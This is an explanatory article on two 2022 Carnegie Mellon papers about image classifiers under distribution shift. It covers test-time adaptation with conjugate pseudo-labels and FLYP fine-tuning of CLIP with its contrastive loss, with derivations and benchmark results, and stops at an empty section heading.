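# Locus Lab on distribution shift: conjugate pseudo-labels and FLYP fine-tuning

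## Classifiers on changed data: what was known in early 2022

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. In wildlife monitoring, for example, ecologists leave cameras in the wild that take a photo when something warm or moving passes. An image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, then identifies the animal. The ecologists train the classifier on photos from existing cameras and want to use it at new sites, where the light, camera angle, vegetation and mix of species differ. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications, reports that models generalise poorly to such sites.

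The camera-trap dataset iWildCam covers 182 animal species. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) describes a split with about 130,000 training photos from 243 cameras and shifted test photos from 48 others. On a dataset like this, a classifier's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new photos from the same source as the training data, here the 243 training cameras. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same measure on the shifted data, here photos from the 48 others.

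In 2022 Locus Lab, Zico Kolter's research group at Carnegie Mellon University, published two papers on distribution shift. *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels* (Goyal, Sun et al., July 2022) used a model's training loss to derive the loss with which it should adapt itself. *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar et al., December 2022) introduced FLYP, which fine-tunes the image-text model CLIP with its own pretraining loss. Sachin Goyal was first author of both papers, jointly with Mingjie Sun on the first. Kolter and Aditi Raghunathan, also at Carnegie Mellon, co-wrote both, and Ananya Kumar of Stanford and Sankalp Garg of Carnegie Mellon joined them for the second. The first paper appeared at NeurIPS 2022 and the second at CVPR 2023.

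The first paper addresses a classifier that is already in use, and the second addresses how to train one before deployment. In the first case, unlabelled photos arrive from a new camera and the original training data may be unavailable, so any improvement has to come from the model and the new photos alone. In the second, the ecologists have a large general-purpose model and labelled photos from their existing cameras, and they must choose a way of training on those photos that will still work at sites that don't have cameras yet.

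### The test sets

Research on both problems uses a shared set of datasets. Most are built around ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, or around CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small photos in 10 and 100 classes.

- ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain artificially damaged copies of the standard test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 types of corruption, among them Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They added four spare types for further experiments, which researchers use for tuning.
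- The five ImageNet shifts are sets of new images for ImageNet classes. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection procedure. ImageNet-R holds paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch holds sketches. ObjectNet shows objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. ImageNet-A consists of natural photos that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong.
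- iWildCam is the camera-trap set from WILDS. Its usual score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.
- FMoW, also from WILDS, asks for the land use in a satellite image, out of 62 categories. Training images date from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. The OOD score is accuracy in the worst region of the world. In an example that Koh and colleagues give, a model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and on 32.8% of those from Africa.

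### Adapting without labels: TENT

A classifier first gives every class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $h_1, \dots, h_k$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss can't be computed on photos from a new camera, because they have no label $y$.

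One old way around this is to make a label, called a pseudo-label, from the model's own prediction. A hard pseudo-label is the most likely class, treated as the truth. A soft pseudo-label keeps the predicted probability of every class, so the example above would have the label (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The model may train on its own mistakes, so users of hard pseudo-labels commonly discard predictions below a confidence threshold.

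Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, a paper for the ICLR conference of 2021, did without explicit labels. Their method, TENT, minimises the softmax-entropy of the predictions,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is near zero when almost all the probability lies on one class and highest when the classes are equally likely. For the example it is 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. It is also what one gets by averaging the cross-entropy over the three possible answers, with the soft pseudo-label as the weights. TENT requires no access to the training data and no change to the original training, a setting that Wang and colleagues called fully test-time adaptation.

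The method changes very little of the network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which take each channel of intermediate features $x$, standardise it with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and then apply a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

TENT replaces the means and standard deviations stored from training with ones computed from each batch of test images. After the network makes its predictions for a batch, TENT takes one gradient step on the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ to lower the average entropy of those predictions, and the new values apply from the next batch on. All other weights stay fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, but when Wang and colleagues let the entropy loss update the whole network, the result was never better than no adaptation. Using batches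 also matters, because a single prediction can reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on the class that is already most likely.

On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, TENT reduced the network's error from 40.8% to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, it reduced the error from 67.2% to 37.3%. Much of the improvement came from recomputing the means and deviations, the part of the method that takes less compute. That step alone, without the entropy loss, reduced the two errors to 17.3% and 42.6%. Hard pseudo-labels gave 15.7% and 41.2%. Adding the entropy loss to renormalisation therefore lowered the error by a few more percentage points, which is still useful. On ImageNet-C, TENT reached 44.0% error, compared with 49.9% for renormalisation alone and 47.4% for the best previous result from training designed for robustness.

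TENT did not improve results on ImageNetV2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, where the shift is natural and subtle. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers in street photos, adaptation raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

Wang and colleagues gave empirical grounds for minimising entropy. Predictions with lower entropy were more often correct, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss. These are correlations, and other measures of confidence might show them too. Later work tried several replacements, such as a pseudo-label loss that tolerates wrong labels, or the entropy of a prediction averaged over altered copies of one image. In July 2022, Goyal, Sun and colleagues judged that the choice of what to minimise had remained "largely heuristic". Nobody had a principle for choosing entropy over the alternatives, or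 for deciding what to do with a classifier trained on a loss other than cross-entropy.

### CLIP and the price of fine-tuning

The second problem in its modern form dates from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training uses batches of 32,768 image-text pairs and a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers its similarity to all the other captions in the batch.

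This makes it possible to build a classifier without training on the task. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a zebra", and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector. For a new image, the zero-shot classifier picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image vector. In effect, the caption vectors are the weights of an ordinary classification layer. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photos.

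Zero-shot CLIP also held up far better than ordinary ImageNet models on shifted images, closing up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift. But it was weak on specialised tasks, scoring below 30% on both iWildCam and FMoW in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021). Anyone with labelled animal photos would therefore want to use them.

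The standard way to do so is full fine-tuning: further training of the image encoder and a classification layer together, with cross-entropy, on the labelled task data. A more cautious option, linear probing, freezes the encoder and trains only the classification layer. Wortsman and colleagues applied both to the largest CLIP model, with ImageNet as the task (accuracy in %):

| Model | ImageNet (ID) | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A | Average of the five shifts |
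|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Linear probing | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten points but lowered it on the shifted sets by almost five. Among the shifted sets, accuracy rose only on ImageNetV2, a close copy of ImageNet. Radford and colleagues had seen the same pattern with a linear classifier and said they could not confidently explain it. One possibility they raised is that training on a single dataset rewards patterns that hold only there. For example, a camera-trap model might rely on the background at a particular site.

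The loss is also hard to notice in advance when tuning on ID data alone. In one comparison by Wortsman and colleagues, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

### LP-FT: a better starting point

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offered a mechanism. Two of them, Ananya Kumar and Raghunathan, went on to co-write the FLYP paper. They analysed a small model that predicts $v^\top B x$, where the matrix $B$ stands for the pretrained encoder and the vector $v$ for the classification layer. Under squared loss, the gradient with respect to $B$ is a sum over the training examples:

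$$\sum_i 2\,(v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term ends in a training input $x_i$. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs, then $x_i^\top u = 0$, so fine-tuning never changes the features $Bu$.

Fine-tuning usually starts with random values in $v$, which are far from good ones. As training corrects $v$, it also moves the features of the training inputs, until the two together fit the training data. Features in directions that the training data did not cover stay where pretraining left them. Because the final $v$ is fitted to the moved features, it predicts poorly from the unmoved ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved a lower bound on the OOD error that holds throughout fine-tuning and grows with the initial error in $v$, so stopping early does not solve the problem.

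Their remedy, LP-FT, is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune the whole network from the resulting classification layer. With $v$ already close to a good value, the encoder has less reason to move. The table gives average accuracies in % over their datasets, which include ten shifts:

| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 |

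The distortion account also predicts that full fine-tuning should do no harm when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor. Consistent with this, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. Other measurements support the theory less clearly. On an animal dataset where the OOD images show unfamiliar species, such as polar bears after training on black bears, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign, but the OOD features in this real network still moved almost as much as the ID features. The proof that LP-FT helps covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone already has no OOD error.

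Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classification layer rather than a random one, and full fine-tuning still lowered accuracy under shift by five points. A random start therefore cannot fully explain the loss.

### WiSE-FT: averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues left fine-tuning as it was and repaired the model afterwards. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes the weights $\theta_0$ of the zero-shot model and the weights $\theta_1$ of the fine-tuned one and mixes them, number by number:

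$$\theta_\alpha = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the zero-shot model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than either. This kind of averaging is called weight ensembling. Trying different values of $\alpha$ requires no new training.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the large CLIP model reached 86.8% on ImageNet and an average of 76.9% on the five shifts. It outperformed both the zero-shot model and the fully fine-tuned one on each measure. Averaging also improved OOD performance over full fine-tuning on the WILDS data, by 6.2 points on iWildCam and 3.5 on FMoW, even though the zero-shot model was poor at both tasks.

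Fine-tuning began at the zero-shot weights, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between those weights and the fine-tuned ones. This was not obvious in advance, because averaging two networks trained from separate random starts typically yields a network no better than chance. Wortsman and colleagues documented the result but left the reason open. The method also needs a pretrained model that can already do the task to some degree, which in practice meant CLIP and similar models.

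LP-FT changes where fine-tuning starts, and WiSE-FT corrects the model afterward. In early 2022, both still fine-tuned with cross-entropy, although CLIP had become robust while training with a different loss.

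## July 2022: deriving the adaptation loss from the training loss

Earlier researchers had chosen adaptation losses by judgement. Goyal and colleagues instead began by searching for one by computer, using a small neural network as the loss. The network takes a classifier's logits for one image and returns a number, and the classifier adapts by changing its weights to lower that number, just as TENT lowers the entropy. Training such a network is a form of meta-learning, in which one model learns how another should learn.

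The training alternates between two steps. Write $\theta$ for the classifier's weights, $h_\theta(x)$ for its logits on image $x$, and $m_\phi$ for the loss network with weights $\phi$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\, m_\phi(h_\theta(x)), \qquad \phi' = \phi - \beta\,\nabla_\phi\, L(h_{\theta'}(x'), y')$$

The update to $\theta$ adapts the classifier without labels. The update to $\phi$ then uses labelled images $(x', y')$ from the shifted data to measure how well the adapted classifier does, and changes the loss network so that the next adaptation works better. Goyal and colleagues wanted to see what the best loss looks like. They did not propose this procedure as an adaptation method, because it requires labels for the shifted data.

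Their classifier was a ResNet-26 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, and the labels came from the four validation corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. On the 15 test corruptions, the learned loss led to 12.35% error, compared with 13.14% for TENT. Plotted against one logit with the others fixed, it closely followed the formula

$$\alpha\, H(\mathrm{softmax}(h/T))$$

This is TENT's softmax-entropy, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ and with the logits divided by a temperature $T$. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident. The loss network learned this form even though it could have represented a great many other functions of the logits. A plot of one logit could hide differences elsewhere, so they also adapted the classifier with the fitted formula in place of the network, and the error was 12.32%.

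Goyal and colleagues repeated the search with other architectures, datasets, corruption types and severities, and with a different loss $L$ in the labelled step. The learned loss changed shape only when they changed the loss used to train the classifier. For a classifier trained with squared loss, the search found a loss close to a negative quadratic function of the logits. That loss gave 13.48% error, compared with 14.57% for entropy, and a fitted quadratic did slightly better.

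The formula did not capture all of the learned loss's advantage over plain entropy. For a classifier trained on house-number photos (SVHN) and adapted to handwritten digits (USPS), the learned loss gave 20.13% error. The fitted entropy gave 22.22%, only slightly better than the 22.57% of plain entropy.

### From the training loss to a loss without labels

Goyal and colleagues used the convex conjugate, a standard construction in optimisation, to explain these shapes. Kolter (2022) also gave an invited talk on it, *Test-time adaptation via the convex conjugate*, at an ICML workshop.

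Many training losses have the form

$$L(h, y) = f(h) - y^\top h$$

where $h$ is the vector of logits and $y$ is the label, written as a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The product $y^\top h$ is then the logit of the correct class. Cross-entropy has this form with $f(h) = \log \sum_i e^{h_i}$. So does squared loss, $\tfrac12\|h-y\|^2$, with $f(h) = \tfrac12\|h\|^2$, once one drops the term $\tfrac12\|y\|^2$, which is the same for every true label.

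Now suppose that a large network has trained until its logits for each training image are about as good as they can be for that image's label. The loss on the image is then close to

$$\min_h \{f(h) - y^\top h\} = -f^*(y)$$

where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to $h$ is zero. That gradient is $\nabla f(h) - y$, so

$$y = \nabla f(h)$$

This equation recovers the label from the logits alone. Putting $\nabla f(h)$ in place of $y$ gives a loss that needs no label:

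$$L_{\text{conj}}(h) = f(h) - \nabla f(h)^\top h = -f^*(\nabla f(h))$$

It equals the training loss with $\nabla f(h)$ as the label, and Goyal and colleagues therefore call $\nabla f(h)$ the conjugate pseudo-label.

For cross-entropy, $\nabla f(h)$ is the softmax of the logits, and $L_{\text{conj}}$ is the softmax-entropy that TENT minimises. For squared loss, $\nabla f(h)$ is $h$, and $L_{\text{conj}}$ is $-\tfrac12\|h\|^2$, a negative quadratic. The derivation explains both shapes that the search had found, but not the temperature, which Goyal and colleagues added because it helped in practice.

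In a two-class example with logits $(\ln 4, 0)$, or about (1.39, 0), the softmax is (0.8, 0.2). If the model was trained with cross-entropy, the softmax is its conjugate pseudo-label, and its adaptation loss is the entropy, 0.50. If it was trained with squared loss, its conjugate pseudo-label is the logits, (1.39, 0), and its adaptation loss is $-0.96$. A hard pseudo-label would be (1, 0) in both cases.

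Wang and Wibisono (2022) make the same comparison in *Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation*, for a linear model with a single score and the labels $+1$ and $-1$. The hard label is the sign of the score, whatever the training loss. The conjugate label is the score for squared loss, and the hyperbolic tangent of the score for logistic and exponential loss. They go on to prove convergence results.

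### The label has to move with the logits

Programs for self-training often compute a pseudo-label and then treat it as a constant. With a conjugate pseudo-label, this would stop all learning. If $y$ is a constant, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $\nabla f(h) - y$, and since $y = \nabla f(h)$, the result is zero. The gradient has to pass through the pseudo-label as well, which gives

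$$\nabla L_{\text{conj}}(h) = -\nabla^2 f(h)\, h$$

where $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the cross-entropy example this is $(-0.22, 0.22)$. A step against the gradient therefore raises the higher logit and lowers the other one, and the model becomes more confident. For squared loss the gradient is $-h$, so a step simply makes the logits larger.

Rusak, Schneider and colleagues had studied the same distinction for cross-entropy in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). In their simplified model of learning from two data points, training changes nothing if the soft labels stay fixed and use the same temperature as the predictions. On ImageNet-C's validation corruptions, recomputing the soft labels after each pass over the data lowered the mean corruption error, which scales errors by those of the older network AlexNet, from 69.5% to 60.1%. With entropy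 minimisation, where the label changes at every step, the error was 50.0%.

### How well the premises hold

The derivation assumes that training has brought the loss close to its minimum. With cross-entropy, finite logits never reach the minimum exactly, because the softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1, but a well-trained network can come close. If there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy is 0.01 and the entropy is 0.06, so one reasonably approximates the other. Goyal and colleagues describe this part of their argument as "rather informal".

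Using the loss on new data also requires the source model, meaning the model before adaptation, to be near the best one for the shifted data. If it gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong class, the cross-entropy is 4.6 but the entropy is only 0.06, and minimising the entropy makes the model more confident in its mistake. The source models trained with cross-entropy had errors of 29.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 62.26% on CIFAR-100-C and 61.89% on ImageNet-C. They were wrong about most images on two of the three datasets, so they can hardly be described as near the optimum there. Adaptation still helped, partly because recomputing the batch normalisation statistics already removes many errors, as the TENT experiments had shown.

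The approximation also holds only locally. In the squared-loss example, the adaptation loss of $-0.96$ is below $-0.5$, the lowest value that $f(h) - y^\top h$ can take with a true label. The adaptation loss has no lower limit, so a model could reduce it indefinitely by enlarging its logits. Entropy has a minimum, but Rusak and colleagues found that entropy minimisation also collapsed after enough passes over the test data. Conjugate pseudo-labels therefore depend on the usual precautions of test-time adaptation, such as updating few parameters for a short time.

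### A label for PolyLoss

For cross-entropy the theory leads back to TENT, so its new predictions concern models trained in other ways. The main test case was PolyLoss, which Leng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *PolyLoss*, had proposed a few months earlier. They started from the expansion of cross-entropy in powers of $1-P$, where $P$ is the probability given to the correct class:

$$-\log P = (1-P) + \tfrac12(1-P)^2 + \tfrac13(1-P)^3 + \dots$$

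They saw no reason why the coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on should be the best for every task. Cutting the series short did not work well, since a ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed more than 600 terms to match ordinary cross-entropy. Tuning hundreds of coefficients was not feasible either. They therefore kept the whole series and changed only its first coefficient:

$$L_{\text{Poly-1}} = -\log P + \varepsilon\,(1-P)$$

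The value of $\varepsilon$ depends on the task. This version, Poly-1, raised the ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.3% to 76.7%, and adjusting two or three coefficients added at most another 0.1 points. The gain was larger in object detection, where the average recall of a Mask R-CNN model rose from 47.2 to 49.7.

PolyLoss does not directly fit the form $f(h) - y^\top h$, because the extra term makes the label multiply something other than the logits. Goyal and colleagues wrote it as $f(h) - y^\top g(h)$, with the same $f$ as for cross-entropy and

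$$g(h) = h - \varepsilon\,(1 - \mathrm{softmax}(h))$$

Setting the gradient to zero and solving for the label, with $z = \mathrm{softmax}(h)$, gives

$$\tilde y = \left(I + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{diag}(z) - \varepsilon\, z z^\top\right)^{-1} z$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathrm{diag}(z)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal. The formula returns the softmax when $\varepsilon = 0$. In the example, where the softmax is (0.8, 0.2), it gives (0.73, 0.27) at $\varepsilon = 1$ and (0.60, 0.40) at $\varepsilon = 6$.

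The pseudo-label is softer than the prediction because PolyLoss with a positive $\varepsilon$ encourages overconfidence, and the conjugate pseudo-label reverses this. For example, if 60% of a set of indistinguishable images belonged to one class and 40% to another, a model that minimised PolyLoss with $\varepsilon = 6$ would give the first class a probability of 0.80.

### The rivals and the set-up

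Goyal and colleagues compared their method with hard pseudo-labels, with entropy minimisation and with two newer methods. One was the robust pseudo-labels of Rusak and colleagues, which take the most likely class $i$ as the label but replace cross-entropy with

$$\frac{1 - p_i^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - p_i$, which is much less sensitive to a wrong label. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, robust pseudo-labels did better than entropy minimisation by about one point on ImageNet-C but worse on CIFAR-10-C.

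The other newer method, from *MEMO* (2021), makes several altered copies of one test image, averages the model's predictions for them and minimises the entropy of the average. This rewards agreement as well as confidence. If the predictions for two copies are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each has a low entropy of 0.33, but their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the maximum entropy for two classes, 0.69. The original version updates all of the model's weights for a single image, but Goyal and colleagues used a version that works on batches.

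In their comparison, every method updated the same parts of the network as TENT and made one pass over the test data. The networks were a ResNet-26 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They chose each method's learning rate and temperature based on its error on the four validation corruptions. The CIFAR results are for the highest corruption severity, and the ImageNet-C results are averaged over all five severity levels.

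### Cross-entropy: the effect of temperature

For models trained with cross-entropy, the conjugate method is entropy minimisation with a tuned temperature. The table gives the error in %, first with the temperature left at 1 and then with it tuned.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard pseudo-labels | 13.95 / 13.95 | 45.22 / 45.22 | 45.43 / 45.43 |
| Robust pseudo-labels | 13.97 / 12.85 | 39.80 / 36.37 | 45.68 / 45.61 |
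| MEMO | 12.60 / 12.51 | 38.52 / 37.38 | 48.91 / 48.91 |
| Conjugate (entropy) | 13.07 / 12.51 | 41.15 / 36.10 | 45.82 / 45.36 |

On CIFAR-100-C, robust pseudo-labels and MEMO both had lower error than plain entropy minimisation. Setting the temperature to 2 cut the error of entropy minimisation by five points, bringing it below that of the other two methods even when their temperatures were also tuned. The optimiser and learning rate were the same with and without tuning, so the temperature alone explains this gain. On CIFAR-10-C, the tuned run also used a different optimiser, which may account for some of the improvement.

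The result casts doubt on earlier evidence that newer losses were better than entropy, since much of their lead came from comparing them with entropy at an untuned temperature. It is weaker evidence that entropy is the best loss, because tuned entropy only tied with MEMO on CIFAR-10-C and beat hard pseudo-labels by just 0.07 points on ImageNet-C.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature acts as regularisation, because less confident predictions may keep the updates from changing the model too much. They did not test this explanation.

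### PolyLoss and squared loss

With PolyLoss, the conjugate method differs from entropy minimisation, so the comparison tests the theory more directly. The figures are percentage errors with tuned temperatures. "Softmax pseudo-labels" means PolyLoss with the ordinary softmax as the label.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.22 | 63.91 | 62.18 |
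| Hard pseudo-labels | 13.81 | 40.47 | 45.44 |
| MEMO | 12.33 | 39.23 | 48.21 |
| Entropy minimisation | 12.23 | 38.23 | 45.50 |
| Softmax pseudo-labels | 12.26 | 37.04 | 44.45 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 12.08 | 36.83 | 44.01 |

With temperature tuning, conjugate pseudo-labels had the lowest error on all three datasets, but they beat the best rival by only 0.15 to 0.44 points. Without tuning, the lead on CIFAR-100-C was larger, at 38.17% against 39.90% for MEMO. One likely reason tuning narrows the lead is that a temperature above 1 also softens the predictions. In the two-class example, a temperature of about 3.3 turns the softmax from (0.8, 0.2) into (0.60, 0.40), the same label that the conjugate formula gives at $\varepsilon = 6$. The tuned values are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-10-C, the best temperature was 3 for entropy minimisation and 1.5 for conjugate pseudo-labels,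 and on ImageNet-C the conjugate method did best at 1. The method may therefore be most useful in practice where nobody can tune a temperature.

Goyal and colleagues also tracked the true PolyLoss on CIFAR-10-C, using the test labels only for measurement. It fell most with conjugate pseudo-labels, as one would expect if the label-free loss is a good substitute for the labelled one.

They had no validation set for five other shifts, so they kept the temperature at 1 and took the learning rate from earlier work. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, MNIST-M contains digits on coloured backgrounds, and VisDA-C shifts from synthetic images to real ones. They again trained the models with PolyLoss, and the errors are percentages.

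| Shift | No adaptation | Best rival | Conjugate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 28.33 | 14.28 (entropy) | 10.73 |
| SVHN to USPS | 31.58 | 23.12 (entropy) | 21.62 |
| SVHN to MNIST-M | 61.69 | 49.33 (entropy) | 47.59 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-R | 64.19 | 56.62 (softmax) | 55.63 |
| VisDA-C | 58.13 | 39.63 (softmax) | 38.42 |

These leads are larger, especially from SVHN to MNIST. But this comparison left out MEMO, and using a temperature might have helped the other methods here too. When Goyal and colleagues adapted a cross-entropy model from SVHN to MNIST, setting the temperature to 2 reduced entropy minimisation's error from 14.41% to 9.26%.

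After adaptation with conjugate pseudo-labels, the model trained with PolyLoss had a lower error than the model trained with cross-entropy on ImageNet-C (44.01% against 45.36%), but a higher error on CIFAR-100-C (36.83% against 36.10%). The PolyLoss model lost its advantage on ImageNet-C when it was adapted with entropy minimisation instead, which gave an error of 45.50%.

The evidence from squared loss is weaker. On CIFAR-10-C, conjugate pseudo-labels reached 12.99% error, with robust pseudo-labels at 13.06% and entropy minimisation at 13.24%. On CIFAR-100-C, entropy minimisation with a tuned temperature had slightly lower error than the conjugate method (43.21% against 43.39%). Tuning a temperature could not help the conjugate method here, because dividing the logits by $T$ only multiplies $-\tfrac12\|h\|^2$ by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

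The difference was clearer on artificial data. Goyal and colleagues trained a linear two-class model with exponential loss, $e^{-yz}$, where $z$ is the score and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. They then moved the two clusters of data points by different amounts. Under the largest shift, only the conjugate loss, $2/(e^z + e^{-z})$, improved accuracy, and entropy minimisation made the model worse.

### What remained open

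The tuned results rely on information a deployed model would lack. Goyal and colleagues chose temperatures and learning rates using labelled images from the validation corruptions, which resemble the test corruptions. They acknowledge that adapting without any labels would require "an informed guess" for these values. The ecologists with a new camera, for example, might have no similar labelled photos to tune on.

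The search for the best loss was also limited, because the loss network received only the logits of one image at a time. It could not find a loss that compares images within a batch or uses the classifier's intermediate features. Goyal and colleagues took the learned loss's agreement with the theory as a hint "at some kind of optimality", but they did not claim to have settled which adaptation loss is best or why. They also left open which real-world shifts self-training can help with.

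## December 2022: fine-tuning CLIP with its pretraining loss

The second paper addresses the ecologists' other problem, training CLIP on their labelled photos so that it also works at new sites. Full fine-tuning, LP-FT and WiSE-FT all train with cross-entropy over the task's fixed list of classes. In December 2022, Goyal and colleagues reported better results from keeping CLIP's contrastive loss. Their method, FLYP, turns the labelled photos into image-text pairs and continues pretraining on them.

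### The procedure

One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of $B$ labelled images. Goyal and colleagues used 512 for ImageNet and 256 for other datasets.
2. Turn each label into a caption by picking a template at random and inserting the class name. A photo with the label "zebra" might get the caption "a photo of a zebra" or "a painting of a zebra".
3. Pass the images through the image encoder and the captions through the text encoder. Rescale all the resulting vectors to length 1 and compute the similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$.
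4. Compute the contrastive loss and take a gradient step on the weights of both encoders.

The loss has two sides:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ij}}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{s_{ji}}}$$

The first sum, the image-to-text half, is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second, the text-to-image half, is low when each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other images.

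Vectors of length 1 have similarities between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for the softmax. Even if an image had a similarity of 1 with its own caption and −1 with 511 others, the correct caption would get a probability of only 1.4%. CLIP training therefore multiplies all similarities by a learned scale factor, which *Filter Like You Test* (2025) includes in its statement of the standard CLIP loss. The $s_{ij}$ above are the scaled similarities.

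The finished model classifies images just as zero-shot CLIP does, but with the fine-tuned encoders, so there is no separate classification layer to train.

Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this procedure is new. Others had fine-tuned models with slight variations of it, and Goyal's team mentions one 2021 project that seems to have done much the same without comparing it to other methods. The team presents its contribution as the finding that such an "extremely naive method" outperforms more complex ones.

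### When two images share a class

In pretraining, the captions come from the web, and two images in a batch seldom have the same one. Captions made from class labels repeat all the time. Suppose that a batch has four images of classes A, A, B and C, with one caption per class, so that caption A occurs twice. Suppose also that the first image has scaled similarities of 2 with caption A, 1 with caption B and 0 with caption C. Its image-to-text loss is

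$$-\log\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^2+e^1+e^0} = 0.92$$

The second $e^2$ in the denominator comes from the other A image's caption. The loss treats that caption as a wrong answer, although its text is identical to the right one. Because of this class collision, the loss for this image cannot fall below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however good the model is.

The collision does less damage than one might expect, as the same loss can be written another way:

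$$0.92 = -\log\frac{2e^2}{2e^2+e^1+e^0} + \ln 2 = 0.22 + 0.69$$

The $\ln 2$ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. What is left is a cross-entropy that counts each class as many times as it occurs in the batch. In general, if class $c$ occurs $n_c$ times and the image belongs to class $y$, the image-to-text loss is

$$-\log\frac{n_y e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c e^{s_c}} + \log n_y$$

Half of FLYP's loss is therefore close to the cross-entropy it replaces. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it weights classes by count, which makes the loss in the example 0.22 rather than 0.41. It also compares only the classes present in the batch. If the 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally common, a random batch of 512 images contains about 400 of them. With several templates, the formula is only approximate because the captions of a class differ slightly. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows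 directly from the loss.

The text-to-image half of the loss is less like ordinary cross-entropy, because it compares different images' similarities to the same caption. Ordinary cross-entropy compares one image's similarities to different captions, so an image with similarities of 5, 4 and 3 to captions A, B and C has the same loss as one with 2, 1 and 0. In the text-to-image half, the first image's similarity of 3 to caption C would be high compared with the second's 0, so training would push it down, even though C is the first image's least likely class.

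### Accuracy with and without shift

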